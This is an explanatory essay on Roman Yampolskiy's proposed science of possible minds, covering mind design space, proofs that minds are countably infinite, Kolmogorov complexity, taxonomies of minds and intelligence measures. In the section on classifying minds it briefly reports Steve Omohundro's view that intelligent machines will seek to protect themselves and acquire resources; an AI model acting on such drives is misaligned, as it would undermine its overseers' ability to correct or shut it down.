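# Intellectology: Roman Yampolskiy's proposed science of possible minds

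## What Yampolskiy proposed and what it built on

Intellectology is a proposed science of all possible minds, including those of people, animals and machines, and any others that could exist. The word was coined by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on artificial intelligence (AI) safety and argues that people could not control a superintelligence, a system more intelligent than any human. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) described human intelligence as a single point in a vast range of potential intelligences and proposed a discipline to study the whole range. AI would become the branch of it that designs new minds.

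Most of that preprint consists of short proofs and a survey of earlier classifications. The field itself gets one paragraph, in the conclusion, where Yampolskiy gives it these tasks:

- classify the possible designs of intelligent agents;
- find the limits of intelligence, both the minimum that suffices for general intelligence and the maximum that physics allows;
- help to measure intelligence consistently across very different agents;
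- study systems that repeatedly improve their own design;
- design new intelligences;
- work out how well a less intelligent mind can understand a more intelligent one.

He also raises more theoretical questions about where minds lie. Every program is a string of binary digits and therefore a number, so one can ask how the numbers that encode minds are distributed along the number line. Other questions are how probable the various kinds of mind are, and how evolution, drives and design choices make some regions of the space more crowded than others. He wants the field to look for "attractors" but doesn't define the term. In the mathematics of changing systems, an attractor is a state toward which many different starting points lead, so an attractor among minds would presumably be a design that many others turn into as they evolve or improve themselves. He would also treat intelligence as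 a computational resource alongside time and memory, the two quantities computer scientists usually use to describe what solving a problem requires.

These tasks require different methods. Locating minds on the number line is pure mathematics and needs little more than a definition. Working out which minds are probable requires a theory of how minds come into being. Measuring intelligence requires tests that do not favour humans, as Yampolskiy argues IQ tests do. All of these tasks require first defining what a mind is.

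### What counts as a mind

Yampolskiy concedes that no universal definition of a mind exists and builds his own from examples. Humans have minds. Most people would say the higher animals do too, and some would include lower animals, plants or everything alive. He adds robots and running programs that behave intelligently. He concludes that a mind is "an instantiated intelligence with a knowledgebase about its environment". "Instantiated" means running rather than existing only as a design. For intelligence, he relies on Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

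Yampolskiy then restricts the study to minds that can actively interact with their environment and with other minds. He does not try to refute panpsychism, the view that all matter has something mindlike about it, but declines to spend time on "understanding what a rock is thinking". The restriction is practical, since nobody knows how to investigate a mind that does nothing. However, it also excludes a person who has lost all sensation and movement but still thinks, and few people would deny that such a person has a mind.

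Yampolskiy reasons that if materialism is true, accurate software simulations of human and animal minds, usually called uploads, are possible. Uploads and artificial agents are both programs, so he treats the space of all minds as the space of programs that would exhibit intelligence "if properly embodied". Embodiment here means whatever runs the program and connects it to a physical or simulated environment, such as a robot's body, an avatar in a virtual world, or the isolated computer of a "boxed" AI, one that its makers have cut off from the outside. Strictly, the space contains designs that would become minds if something ran them, since a program stored in a file is not yet a mind.

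The argument from materialism to uploads needs a further premise, computationalism, the thesis that a mind is a computation and can move from one physical medium to another unchanged. Yampolskiy names this thesis later in the preprint as the idea on which uploading rests. Materialism does not imply it. A materialist can hold that brains depend on physical processes that no digital program reproduces exactly, or, with the philosopher John Searle, that simulating a mind no more produces one than simulating a storm makes anything wet. Readers who reject computationalism can still accept much of what Yampolskiy says about programs, but they have no reason to think his account covers human minds.

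That later passage is about how to check whether an upload is a faithful copy. Yampolskiy proposes a variant of the Turing test, in which an examiner converses by text alone. The original person questions the copy about things only the two of them should know, such as passwords, preferences and recent dreams. In another version, a third party asks both the same questions and compares their answers. Questions about the body, such as whether they are hungry, need care because a human and a robot may answer differently even if the copying went perfectly. The examiner also has to work fast, because Yampolskiy holds that two copies become different minds as soon as they begin to have different experiences. The test can expose a bad copy but cannot prove that a copy is perfect, because the examiner asks only finitely many questions and a difference might have shown up only in the answer to one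 that wasn't asked.

### Sloman's space of possible minds

Mind design space is the set of all possible minds, pictured as a map on which similar designs lie close together. The idea predates intellectology; in 1984 Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, wrote "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". Yampolskiy opens his preprint with Sloman's paper and presents his own work as another step toward Sloman's goal.

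Ball (2022), in *The Book of Minds*, quotes Sloman on the differences between adults and infants, between cultures, between humans, chimpanzees, dogs and mice, and between all of these and machines. Even two identical computers behave differently when they run different programs. Sloman concluded from this variety that no single boundary separates things with minds from things without, and that the space of possible minds is not a smooth continuum either. It has many discontinuities and, in his words, "not two but many extremes". Near one extreme are thermostats and engine speed controllers, which few people would call minds. Bacteria and amoebae are simple too, but they respond and adapt in far more advanced ways.

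Sloman wanted the space explored at two levels. The first was a descriptive survey of what different minds can do, including internal behaviour such as recognising a face or appreciating a poem. The second was an exploratory study, which would then seek explanations of those abilities in different virtual machines, which exist as running software rather than as particular pieces of hardware. He kept to this programme in a later paper, *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, where he urged researchers who discuss consciousness to look beyond adult human minds and to study, and try to model, many kinds of mind, natural and artificial.

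Yampolskiy reports Sloman's advice against dividing the universe into minds and non-minds, but his own definition does divide them, and it classes rocks as non-minds. He needs the division because he wants to prove how many minds there are, and counting the members of a set requires a rule for membership. Sloman wanted to compare systems in detail, so he didn't need such a rule. Yampolskiy comes closer to Sloman's view when he speculates that consciousness may come in degrees and vary with a property he calls "mindness", but he doesn't use this idea in his proofs.

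Sloman and Yampolskiy also differ over which minds to study. Sloman told Ball that AI researchers should worry less about how close machines come to humans and learn more about cognition in other animals, including squirrels, weaver birds, elephants and spiders. Yampolskiy says very little about animals. He treats all the animal minds on Earth as one small region of the space of possible minds, and his survey is mostly about artificial and hypothetical minds.

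Sloman believes his thinking on the subject has gone largely unnoticed. Ball disagrees and reports that several leading AI researchers credit the 1984 paper with a catalytic effect, though he thinks the mapping itself has scarcely begun. Murray Shanahan took up the phrase in *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018) and credits it to Sloman. He includes extraterrestrial minds in the space, along with creatures that could have evolved but never did.

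### Yudkowsky's map

The second source is a diagram by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and theorist of AI risk. In a 2008 book chapter that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky describes a huge map with a tiny circle in one corner that contains all humans. A slightly larger circle around it contains all biological life. The rest of the map is the space of minds in general. The whole map sits within a still larger space of optimization processes, which steer toward some outcomes over others. This larger space includes natural selection, which produces complex machinery but is not a mind.

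Yudkowsky draws the inner regions differently in his essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, on the site Read the Sequences. He places the human dot inside an ellipse of "transhuman" minds, which may be much smarter than people but are still recognisably people. A region of "posthuman" minds, meaning whatever transhumans might grow into, surrounds that ellipse, and minds in general fill the rest. The human dot is small because humans are a sexually reproducing species with a shared brain architecture, so they cannot differ much. Artificial minds have no such constraint, and he writes that any two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. He therefore calls it a trick question to ask what "AIs" will do.

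He supports the warning by counting the minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. There are up to about two to the trillionth power of them, so a claim that all minds do X has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind does X has that many chances to be true. He advises resisting claims about what all minds do or what no mind does, and explaining behaviour by how a particular mind is built.

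The number of candidate programs is a good reason to distrust generalisations that people reach by imagining themselves in a machine's place, but a generalisation can still be true of every candidate. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. This holds for all two to the trillionth power candidates because it follows from what a program is. Any claim about all minds in intellectology has to be of this kind, and Yampolskiy's proofs are attempts to establish such claims.

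Yampolskiy takes from the map the idea that human minds occupy only a small region of it. He puts the number of people alive at about 7 billion and the number who have ever lived at about 100 billion, and calls them very homogeneous in both body and brain design. The map has no scale, and neither he nor Yudkowsky gives a rule for measuring how far apart two designs are, so the sizes of the circles illustrate a conviction rather than a measurement.

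### Four versions of the text

The October 2014 preprint already contains both the name "intellectology" and its agenda, though later writers often date intellectology to 2015 and cite Yampolskiy's book, *Artificial Superintelligence* (2016). The book version is chapter 2, "The Space of Mind Designs and the Human Mental Model", and its section headings match those of the preprint, including the one on cloning minds. Catalogues disagree about the book's year because it carries the date 2016, while the bookseller O'Reilly gives its release as June 2015.

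A month later, Yampolskiy's *The Space of Possible Mind Designs* (2015) appeared as a ten-page paper in the proceedings of AGI 2015, a conference on artificial general intelligence in Berlin. It is shorter than the preprint and does not cite the preprint's sources on merging minds, reincarnation, the drives and goals of machines, or computationalism, so the passages that rest on those sources were probably cut too. Yampolskiy also dropped the 2014 abstract's promise of a list of open problems for the new field from the conference abstract.

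Yampolskiy (2023) published a revised version of the paper, *Taxonomies of Intelligence*, in Seeds of Science, a journal for speculative work whose volunteer reviewers vote and comment on submissions. The new title puts the survey of classifications first, and the new abstract offers "a compendium of open research questions". The wording of the central premise is a little softer, since he began in 2014 by "equating all minds to software" and in 2023 by "conceptualizing" them as software. The bibliography keeps all 68 of the preprint's entries and adds ten, eight of which Yampolskiy wrote or co-wrote. The additions cover tests for machine consciousness, the differences between human and machine intelligence, the language model GPT-4 and the limits of controlling AI. Over the decade his concerns had shifted toward what people can and cannot control, but he kept the 2014 framework.

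### Yampolskiy's hopes for the field, and its first readers

Yampolskiy ends the preprint by comparing intellectology with three earlier advances that each opened a universe to study. Galileo's observations led to observational astronomy, the study of the physical universe. James Watson and Francis Crick's discovery of the structure of DNA led to genetics, the study of a universe of blueprints for organisms. Stephen Wolfram's work on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules, opened up a universe of computational processes. Intellectology would next open up "the universe of minds."

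The comparison is historically loose, since geneticists had been at work for half a century before Watson and Crick published in 1953. Its larger weakness is that Yampolskiy was announcing a field before its founding discovery. Galileo had already seen moons around Jupiter through a telescope, Watson and Crick had a structure that fitted the X-ray evidence, and Wolfram had run his automata. Yampolskiy expected the discovery to come from projects to simulate or reverse-engineer the human brain, which would show human intelligence to be one case among a great many.

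He also predicted that intellectology will highlight the "inhumanity of most possible minds" and the danger of putting such minds in charge of humanity. "Inhumanity" can mean cruelty or mere unlikeness to humans, and the map supports only the second meaning. "Most" is also hard to define when the set of minds is infinite. His concern is practical, though. Elsewhere in the preprint he calls the inability to predict an AI's behaviour highly undesirable for safety.

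Early reviewers of the book disagreed about its worth. An unsigned blog review from September 2015, *Intellectology and Other Ideas*, welcomed chapter 2 for raising issues the reviewer had not met anywhere else. The reviewer observed that most discussions of AI assume progress in one direction, up to human-level intelligence and then past it, whereas Yampolskiy expects many different minds with many different purposes. The reviewer especially liked his questions about operations on minds, such as whether two minds could be added together, whether one could be divided into several, and whether a computer virus could turn one mind into another of a predictable type. The reviewer also wondered about taking the derivative of a mind, which suggests that the analogy with mathematics had gone far beyond any definition of the operations.

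A month earlier, Peter (2015) had reviewed the book in *Artificial Superintelligence*, a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog. He called the book strange and recommended it only to people who had already read other authors on the subject. He did not discuss intellectology. He complained that Yampolskiy seemed to have little experience writing useful code, only occasionally tried to separate the important ideas from the jokes, and had not adapted chapters first published as separate papers to fit together. The friendlier reviewer also noticed that the chapters overlapped.

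Yampolskiy continued to use the word in *High Performance Computing of Possible Minds*. There, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2017) present intellectology as a new field and take up the small question of which activities a mind could perform during its lifetime without getting bored. They start from the claim that the space of possible minds is infinite, which is also the first result Yampolskiy derives in the preprint.

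## Counting and listing possible minds

Yampolskiy equates minds with programs. He counts them by reading each program's string of binary digits as an integer, which gives every mind a number.

Different programs can convert to the same integer. The strings 101 and 0101, for example, are both five in binary. Putting an extra 1 at the front of every string solves this, since 1101 is thirteen and 10101 is twenty-one. To run the strings, Yampolskiy assumes a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, but there are many such machines, and an integer that encodes a mind on one may encode gibberish on another. He writes that a unique number can represent each mind, but he is strictly counting programs, and one mind may have many numbers because programmers can produce the same behaviour in endlessly many ways.

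### The objection that programs are not minds

Searle's Chinese room argument challenges the step of treating minds as software. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to one another. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to return answers that seem fluent, without understanding any of them. A computer running the same rules has nothing that the person lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* traces the argument to the claims that brains cause minds and that rules for manipulating symbols do not give the symbols meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the broader conclusion is that minds must result from biological processes.

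Computationalists usually answer with the systems reply. They argue that the person is only one component, and that the whole system of person, rulebook and notes understands Chinese, much as a brain can although no single neuron does. Searle responded that the person could become the whole system by memorising the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. Computationalists answer that the person's brain would then be running a second mind that understands Chinese, and that the first mind's ignorance is not evidence about the second.

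Whether Searle is right affects what Yampolskiy's count means, but not the count itself. Yampolskiy defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which a program can have without understanding anything. If Searle is right, Yampolskiy has counted programs that behave intelligently, few or none of which are minds.

### Three proofs that minds are infinite in number

Yampolskiy begins with identical twins, who share the same genes but have distinct minds because their experiences differ. He infers that a single unique fact is enough to distinguish one mind from another. If a mind M has a favourite number N, then a copy of M whose favourite number is N+1 is a new mind. One can repeat this step forever, so there are infinitely many possible minds.

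Another of his proofs varies the design. One version of a mind pauses for one nanosecond after every computational step, the next pauses for two, the next for three, and so on. Each version is a different design, and he remarks that in a shared environment the faster ones would dominate the slower ones in proportion to their speed. His last proof varies the body instead, giving one design more and more sensors or manipulators to control.

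The resulting set is countable, meaning that one can list its members as first, second, third and so on. Any infinite set of integers is countable, because one can go through the integers in order and skip those that don't qualify. Georg Cantor proved that no list can include every infinitely long string of digits, but minds are countable because every program has a finite length.

Steinhart's *Supermachines and Superminds* (2003) explores what minds might exist without that restriction. One example is the accelerating Turing machine, which performs each step faster than the last and so completes infinitely many steps in a finite time. Such a machine can still run a finite program, so including it would leave the set of minds countable. But Steinhart also considers minds with infinitely complex bodies that think in infinitely long sentences. If a mind's memory could hold any infinite string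 of digits, there would be at least as many possible minds as such strings, and no list could include them all. Steinhart doubts that machines like this exist in our universe, and Yampolskiy's assumption seems reasonable for minds that could exist here.

### What the proofs leave out

The minds in these proofs are nearly identical. M thinks and plans the same way whether its favourite number is 7 or 8, and Yampolskiy grants that the delayed minds may have comparable problem-solving abilities. The proofs therefore show that there are infinitely many possible minds, but not that there is more than one kind.

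Yampolskiy recognises that the principle about single facts has the awkward consequence that learning anything turns one mind into another. Someone who reads a newspaper becomes a long series of minds. He adds that a person who is drunk, in pain or short of sleep is effectively a different mind for a while. Counted this way, a mind is closer to a momentary state than to a lasting individual.

The proof from sensors also fits badly with the rest of the argument, because it keeps the design fixed and changes only the body, while the integer encodes the design. One could count pairs of programs and bodies instead. These pairs would still be countable if every body had a finite description, but a program's number alone would no longer identify a mind.

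A mind also needs memory to store its favourite number. Forty bits can represent only 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, different favourite numbers. A different encoding would change which numbers fit but not how many. Each mind in Yampolskiy's series needs only finite memory, but the series can continue for ever only if memory has no upper limit. Pauses are limited in the same way, since a forty-bit timer that counts nanoseconds runs out after about 18 minutes. An 89-bit timer could produce a pause longer than the present age of the universe, but a mind that slow would hardly meet Yampolskiy's requirement that minds actively interact with their environment.

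Any mind built from a limited amount of matter has limited memory. Steinhart argues that a living cell has finitely many possible inputs, outputs and internal states, and that every organism, as a network of cells, is therefore a finite-state machine. A true Turing machine has infinite memory, and he calls its physical existence controversial. If memory is capped, the number of possible minds is finite. For example, Yudkowsky considered minds that could be specified in a trillion bits, and there are finitely many of those. There are infinitely many possible minds in mathematics, but there may be only finitely many in any given region of the physical world.

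### The listing procedure

Yampolskiy next claims that a simple algorithm can generate every mind. The algorithm takes an integer, such as 42, checks whether it encodes a mind, adds it to a list if it does, and moves on to the next integer. It should start from zero, or it will miss any minds encoded by integers below 42.

He calls this a variant of Levin search, a method devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, but the resemblance is slight. Hutter (2007) explains in *Algorithmic information theory* that Levin search runs all programs side by side to solve a problem whose answers are quick to check. Each program's share of the computing time halves with every extra bit of length, so a ten-bit program gets about a thousandth of the time and a twenty-bit program about a millionth. The search checks each output and discards the wrong ones. Because the programs share the time, one that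 never finishes cannot hold up the others.

Yampolskiy's procedure checks the integers one at a time, so a single check that never finished would stop the list permanently. Levin search also needs a fast check, but the hard part of searching for minds is checking whether an integer encodes one. Without the check, the procedure just counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, which lists every mind along with every integer that doesn't encode one.

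Yampolskiy acknowledges the difficulty and cites Rice's theorem, which states that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. To see why the theorem applies to minds, suppose someone had built a perfect mind detector. Take any program A, and write a new program that first runs A and then, if A ever stops, behaves exactly like some known mind. The new program is a mind if A stops and not if A runs for ever. The detector would therefore reveal whether any given program stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. The theorem still allows detectors that are right about many programs, or that sometimes give no answer.

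Minds are countable, so a complete list of them exists in the mathematical sense, but countability alone does not give us a way to write it out. Similarly, the programs that never stop form a countable set, yet no algorithm can list exactly those programs.

### Would a time limit help?

To remedy this, Yampolskiy puts an arbitrary time limit on the check. The check then always finishes, but it may give the wrong answer, as examples from his own delay proof show. Suppose the check runs each program for an hour and M needs a million steps to show any intelligence. With a pause of one nanosecond per step, the pauses add up to a thousandth of a second and M passes. With a pause of 3.6 million nanoseconds per step, the pauses alone use up the hour and M fails. Of the infinitely many delayed minds, the check accepts fewer than 3.6 million and rejects the rest. A longer limit would accept more of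 them, but any fixed limit accepts only finitely many.

A check that inspected the code instead of running it might recognise the pauses and ignore them, but it would make mistakes on other programs. Rice's theorem implies that any check that always finishes is wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could correct those mistakes with a table of exceptions and produce a perfect check, which the theorem rules out.

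Steadily increasing the time limit works better. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) describes dovetailing, in which the first program runs on every second step, the second program on every second one of the remaining steps, and so on. Every program eventually gets as much time as it needs. A simple version for minds would test the first ten integers for ten seconds each, then the first hundred for a hundred seconds each, and so on. Each delayed version of M would pass in some round. However, the list would no longer be in numerical order, and failing a round would never rule a program out, since it might pass a later one.

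Even this works only if a finite amount of behaviour can establish that a program is a mind. It can if a mind is anything that passes a fixed test. But if a mind must keep pursuing goals competently in an open-ended range of environments, no finite test is enough, because a program could behave intelligently for a million steps and then repeat one word forever. Yampolskiy doesn't specify how much intelligent behaviour is enough.

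### Measuring the complexity of a design

A mind's position on the list indicates little about how complicated it is. Yampolskiy contrasts 10^13, which is large but has a short description, with a number made of 10,000 random digits. He suggests measuring designs by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Hutter illustrates the idea with two strings of 64 binary digits. One is fully described as "01" repeated 32 times. The other has no apparent pattern, and presumably the only way to describe it is to write it out.

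Yampolskiy calls a mind "elegant" if its string compresses to something much shorter, and "efficient" if the string is the shortest possible representation of that mind. He suspects elegant minds might be easier to discover, which is plausible if the search favours short programs.

The measure also shows how little the favourite-number minds differ. According to Hutter, the complexity of an integer n is at most log n + 2 log log n bits, plus a constant, with logarithms to base two. For a number near a trillion, this comes to about fifty bits. Given a description of M, specifying any one of a trillion variants therefore takes only about fifty more bits, plus a constant.

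No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity of more than a million bits. That short program would be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Hutter notes that one can approximate the value from above. This means running more and more programs for longer and longer, and keeping the shortest one so far that prints the string. The estimate eventually reaches the true value, but in general nobody can tell when it has.

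Another problem with applying the measure to minds is that it describes the string rather than the behaviour. If a programmer inserts a billion random bits into a part of a program that never runs, the string's complexity rises by about a billion bits, but the mind stays the same. The length of the shortest program that behaves the same way would be a better measure, but identifying that program requires deciding whether two programs behave alike, which no general procedure can do either.

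### The smallest and largest minds

Every collection of positive integers has a least member, so some mind must have the smallest number. Assuming that a universal Turing machine is a type of mind, Yampolskiy suggests a very small one as a candidate. Researchers have found one with four states and six symbols that uses only 22 instructions. However, a universal machine with no program to run has no goals and no knowledge of an environment, so, like a computer with an empty disk, it does not meet his own definition of a mind. Which mind is smallest also depends on the numbering, because a different programming language could put a different mind first.

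Yampolskiy is right that an infinite set of minds has no largest member. He then adds that, because minds must be embodied, the largest mind may be a design at the physical limits of computation. This undermines his claim that there are infinitely many minds. If one mind has the largest number, all the others have smaller numbers, and there are only finitely many of those. He defines a mind as an intelligence that is actually running, so embodiment is part of the definition, and physics would then allow only finitely many minds.

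### Are minds immortal?

Yampolskiy also concludes from the listing procedure that a mind "could never be completely destroyed". He writes that the idea of a mind is always present, even when nothing is running it, and was present before the material universe existed. Anyone with enough computing power could regenerate the mind, which he connects with reincarnation.

Yampolskiy's argument preserves only an integer after a person's death, but he has already written that "a string is not a mind", which is why he requires embodiment. Integers also exist for minds that will never run. Similarly, if a fire destroys the only copy of a poem, the poem is lost even though the number that encodes it still exists in whatever sense numbers exist.

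Listing all the integers could not bring back a particular dead person. A computer doing this would eventually reach that person's mind, but it would also produce vast numbers of near copies with false memories, and nothing in the procedure would identify the right one. Schmidhuber points out that a very short program can compute everything, whereas computing one arbitrary item and nothing else usually takes a great deal of information. He thinks computers could in principle resurrect people, but says this would require a record of the person's "defining parameters", such as the connections in the brain. Anyone with such a record would not need the listing procedure.

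### Minds and the activities they enjoy

In *Artificial Fun*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) try to apply the numbering of minds to the problem of boredom, because some people fear that greatly extended lives, or lives as uploads, would become dull. They take the term "fun space", for non-boring activities, from Yudkowsky. Since strings can represent both minds and information, they define a function, fun(x, y), that is true when mind x has fun processing information y.

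The function requires that mind x can turn y into knowledge, and that x either has never done so before ("novelty fun") or enjoys the process itself ("process fun"). A biologist who finds a new species of beetle by her usual methods has novelty fun. Leonhard Euler already knew Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, so he may have had process fun when he found a different one. Watching a 3D film for the first time can provide both kinds of fun, and washing the dishes provides neither. In the 2017 version, *High Performance Computing of Possible Minds*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy present this distinction as their new result.

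Countability lets them arrange the function as an infinite table, with a numbered row for each mind and a numbered column for each piece of information. Fun space is infinite if "true" appears infinitely often in the table. They say they cannot prove that it does, but Yampolskiy's own argument proves it. Varying the favourite number of a mind that enjoys a particular film gives infinitely many minds that enjoy the film, and each of their rows contains at least one "true".

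It is harder to determine whether a single human row contains infinitely many. Ziesche and Yampolskiy have no formal answer and think some human rows almost certainly do not. They argue from history that, because technology has given people more free time and more to discover, future people will probably have access to still more fun. They also expect that people with enhanced intelligence who find the old challenges too easy will still have new information to enjoy.

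Ziesche and Yampolskiy's definition of fun complicates the question of whether a person will eventually run out of it. They count any new information that a mind can absorb as fun, although they observe elsewhere that many novelties bore people. Each row of their table also represents a mind with a fixed stock of knowledge. If learning a fact makes someone a different mind, as Yampolskiy's first proof assumes, a person moves to a new row with everything they learn, and no single row is enough to determine whether their fun will run out. Numbering the rows doesn't help to fill them in either. The sample entries are random, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for working out what a program would enjoy from its code.

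They also infer that most possible minds are more intelligent than humans, because human minds can perform only a limited number of cognitive algorithms. Counting does not support this. By the favourite-number argument, a mind duller than any human has infinitely many variants, and so does a brilliant one, so both groups are countably infinite and neither outnumbers the other. Showing that one kind of mind is more common requires giving different minds different weights.

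## Classifying minds and judging which kinds are likely

Judging which kinds of mind are common requires a list of kinds. Yampolskiy sorts minds first by the origin of their design. A mind may be copied from another, as an upload is, or it may evolve, naturally or artificially, or be designed to have particular properties. He also includes Boltzmann brains, which are complete minds that form when particles come together by chance, and minds nested inside other minds, such as one that a far more powerful mind imagines in detail.

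He also sorts minds by what they know at the start, which may be nothing, general knowledge, or a few specialised subjects. His remaining axes are embodiment, ability and goals. He borrows his approach to ability from computational complexity theory, which groups problems by how fast the work of solving them grows as they get larger. This would group minds by the hardest class of problem they can solve efficiently, but the classes are too coarse to separate a child from a professor.

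A mind may have no final goal, one goal, several in order of priority, or goals that change at random. Yampolskiy reports Steve Omohundro's view that intelligent machines will want to improve themselves, acquire resources and protect themselves. He also reports Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. These views are compatible, because resources help with almost any goal. If both are right, minds with very different goals could still pursue them in similar ways.

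### Comparing the classifications

Yampolskiy's survey lists fifteen properties from Sloman's 1984 paper, most of them contrasts such as moving or stationary, fixed or reprogrammable, and able or unable to model others. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, classifies minds mainly by embodiment. In his scheme, a mind may control one body, several bodies or a changing number of them, or it may not use a body in the ordinary way. He also includes minds made up of cooperating minds, which he calls mindplexes.

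J. Storrs Hall, who has written a book on the future of AI, classifies developing AIs by comparing them with people. Hypohuman minds fall below human capacity, and diahuman minds reach it in some areas but lack general intelligence. Parahuman minds resemble human ones, while allohuman minds are as capable as people but in different areas. Epihuman minds are slightly beyond the human level, and hyperhuman minds are far beyond it.

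The table applies these schemes to a dog, a chess engine and a language-model agent, which is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks with software tools.

| | Sloman | Goertzel | Hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Moves, learns, models others to some extent | Singly embodied | Hypohuman |
| Chess engine | Stationary, revises its plans, cannot choose another goal | Non-embodied | Diahuman, roughly |
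| Language-model agent | Takes new instructions, draws logical inferences, models others | Flexibly embodied | No single grade |

Hall's grades work badly for both machines. A chess engine beats every human at chess and can do nothing else. The agent does better than most people in some subjects and worse in others, so it could count as diahuman, allohuman or hyperhuman depending on the task. Goertzel's scheme avoids this problem by leaving out ability, but his categories overlap. For instance, he also lists "classical" and "quantum" minds, so the dog and both machines each fit "classical" as well as another of his categories. Sloman's separate properties describe the agent best, although "moving or stationary" is hard to apply to a program that can operate a computer on another continent.

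Yampolskiy's own classification of minds by origin also has no category that fits the agent well. A language model starts as random numbers, which training adjusts until the model predicts human writing well. It isn't a copy of anyone's mind, and nobody specified its abilities one by one. Artificial evolution is the closest category, but most training adjusts a single model rather than breeding a population.

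Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, is less systematic in *A Taxonomy of Minds*, a post on his blog The Technium. His 29 entries include hive minds, a mind that needs a protector while it develops, and "guardian angels" trained to enhance one person's mind and useless to anyone else. He warns that the entries are in no order and may contradict one another. His one general principle is that, because of trade-offs, a mind that is better at some things will be worse at others. This is plausible for minds with equal resources, but a mind with a thousand times the computing power of another might be better at everything.

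Ivan Havel, a Czech computer scientist, proposed a space with one axis for every conceivable ability. Each intelligence is a point, and those further from the origin have more of the abilities. The space can represent a language model's uneven abilities, because a point can be far out on one axis and near zero on another. However, it leaves out goals, so a kind mind and a cruel one with equal abilities would occupy the same point. Placing real minds in the space also requires a scale for each axis.

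### Intelligence as a single number

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines a single score for any agent, rather than separate axes. In its model, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent wins a dollar if it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one, but if they are heavily biased, an agent that tracks past results will do better.

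The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Success in a ten-bit environment can add at most 1/1024 to the score, and success in a twenty-bit one about a millionth.

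Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. On intelligence tests, 10 is the correct answer because it follows from the simpler rule.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low under this measure. Chess is a fairly complex environment, so it has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue fails in nearly every other environment. It scores below a simple program that records which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one. Deep Blue's low score fits the measure's aim of assessing general intelligence.

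Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program computes K for every environment. The sum also has infinitely many terms, and the rewards may extend over an endless future. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the score as only asymptotically computable and look for an approximation that could serve as a practical test.

The choice of programming language matters too. Changing the language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but an environment's weight depends exponentially on K. A shift of twenty bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million, which could reverse the ranking of two agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the weighting itself and the appeal to Occam's razor.

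AIXI has the highest possible score. It is a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so no integer encodes it and it lies outside Yampolskiy's space of minds.

### Humans, animals and machines on common scales

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, has co-written several of the main attempts to measure different minds together. In *Mapping Intelligence*, Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues planned an atlas that would cover people, animals, machines and groups. They found that many existing maps of minds, including Yampolskiy's, were figurative and contained no measurements. Maps with data covered much less. One, for example, compared children, chimpanzees and orangutans on social and physical tasks. Few tests worked across species, let alone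 on machines.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a usable method for language models. It rates the demands of a question on 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 and above. For example, a question about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

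Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that demand no more on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding many more copies of the hardest questions would push its accuracy below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Each model gets a profile of 18 abilities, much like a point in Havel's space. Larger models mainly had more knowledge, while models that reason step by step did better at logic and, more surprisingly, at modelling other minds. Microsoft's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research* lists a version of the paper in *Nature* in April 2026.

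These levels do not mean the same thing on every scale. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tried to link each level to the share of the world's population that would succeed at tasks of that level. The original rule of thumb was that each step up should cut this share to a tenth. They estimated that a step divides it by about 32 for the volume of work and about 5 for knowledge, and barely changes it for comprehension. A model at level 4 on two scales may therefore be exceptional by human standards on one and ordinary on the other.

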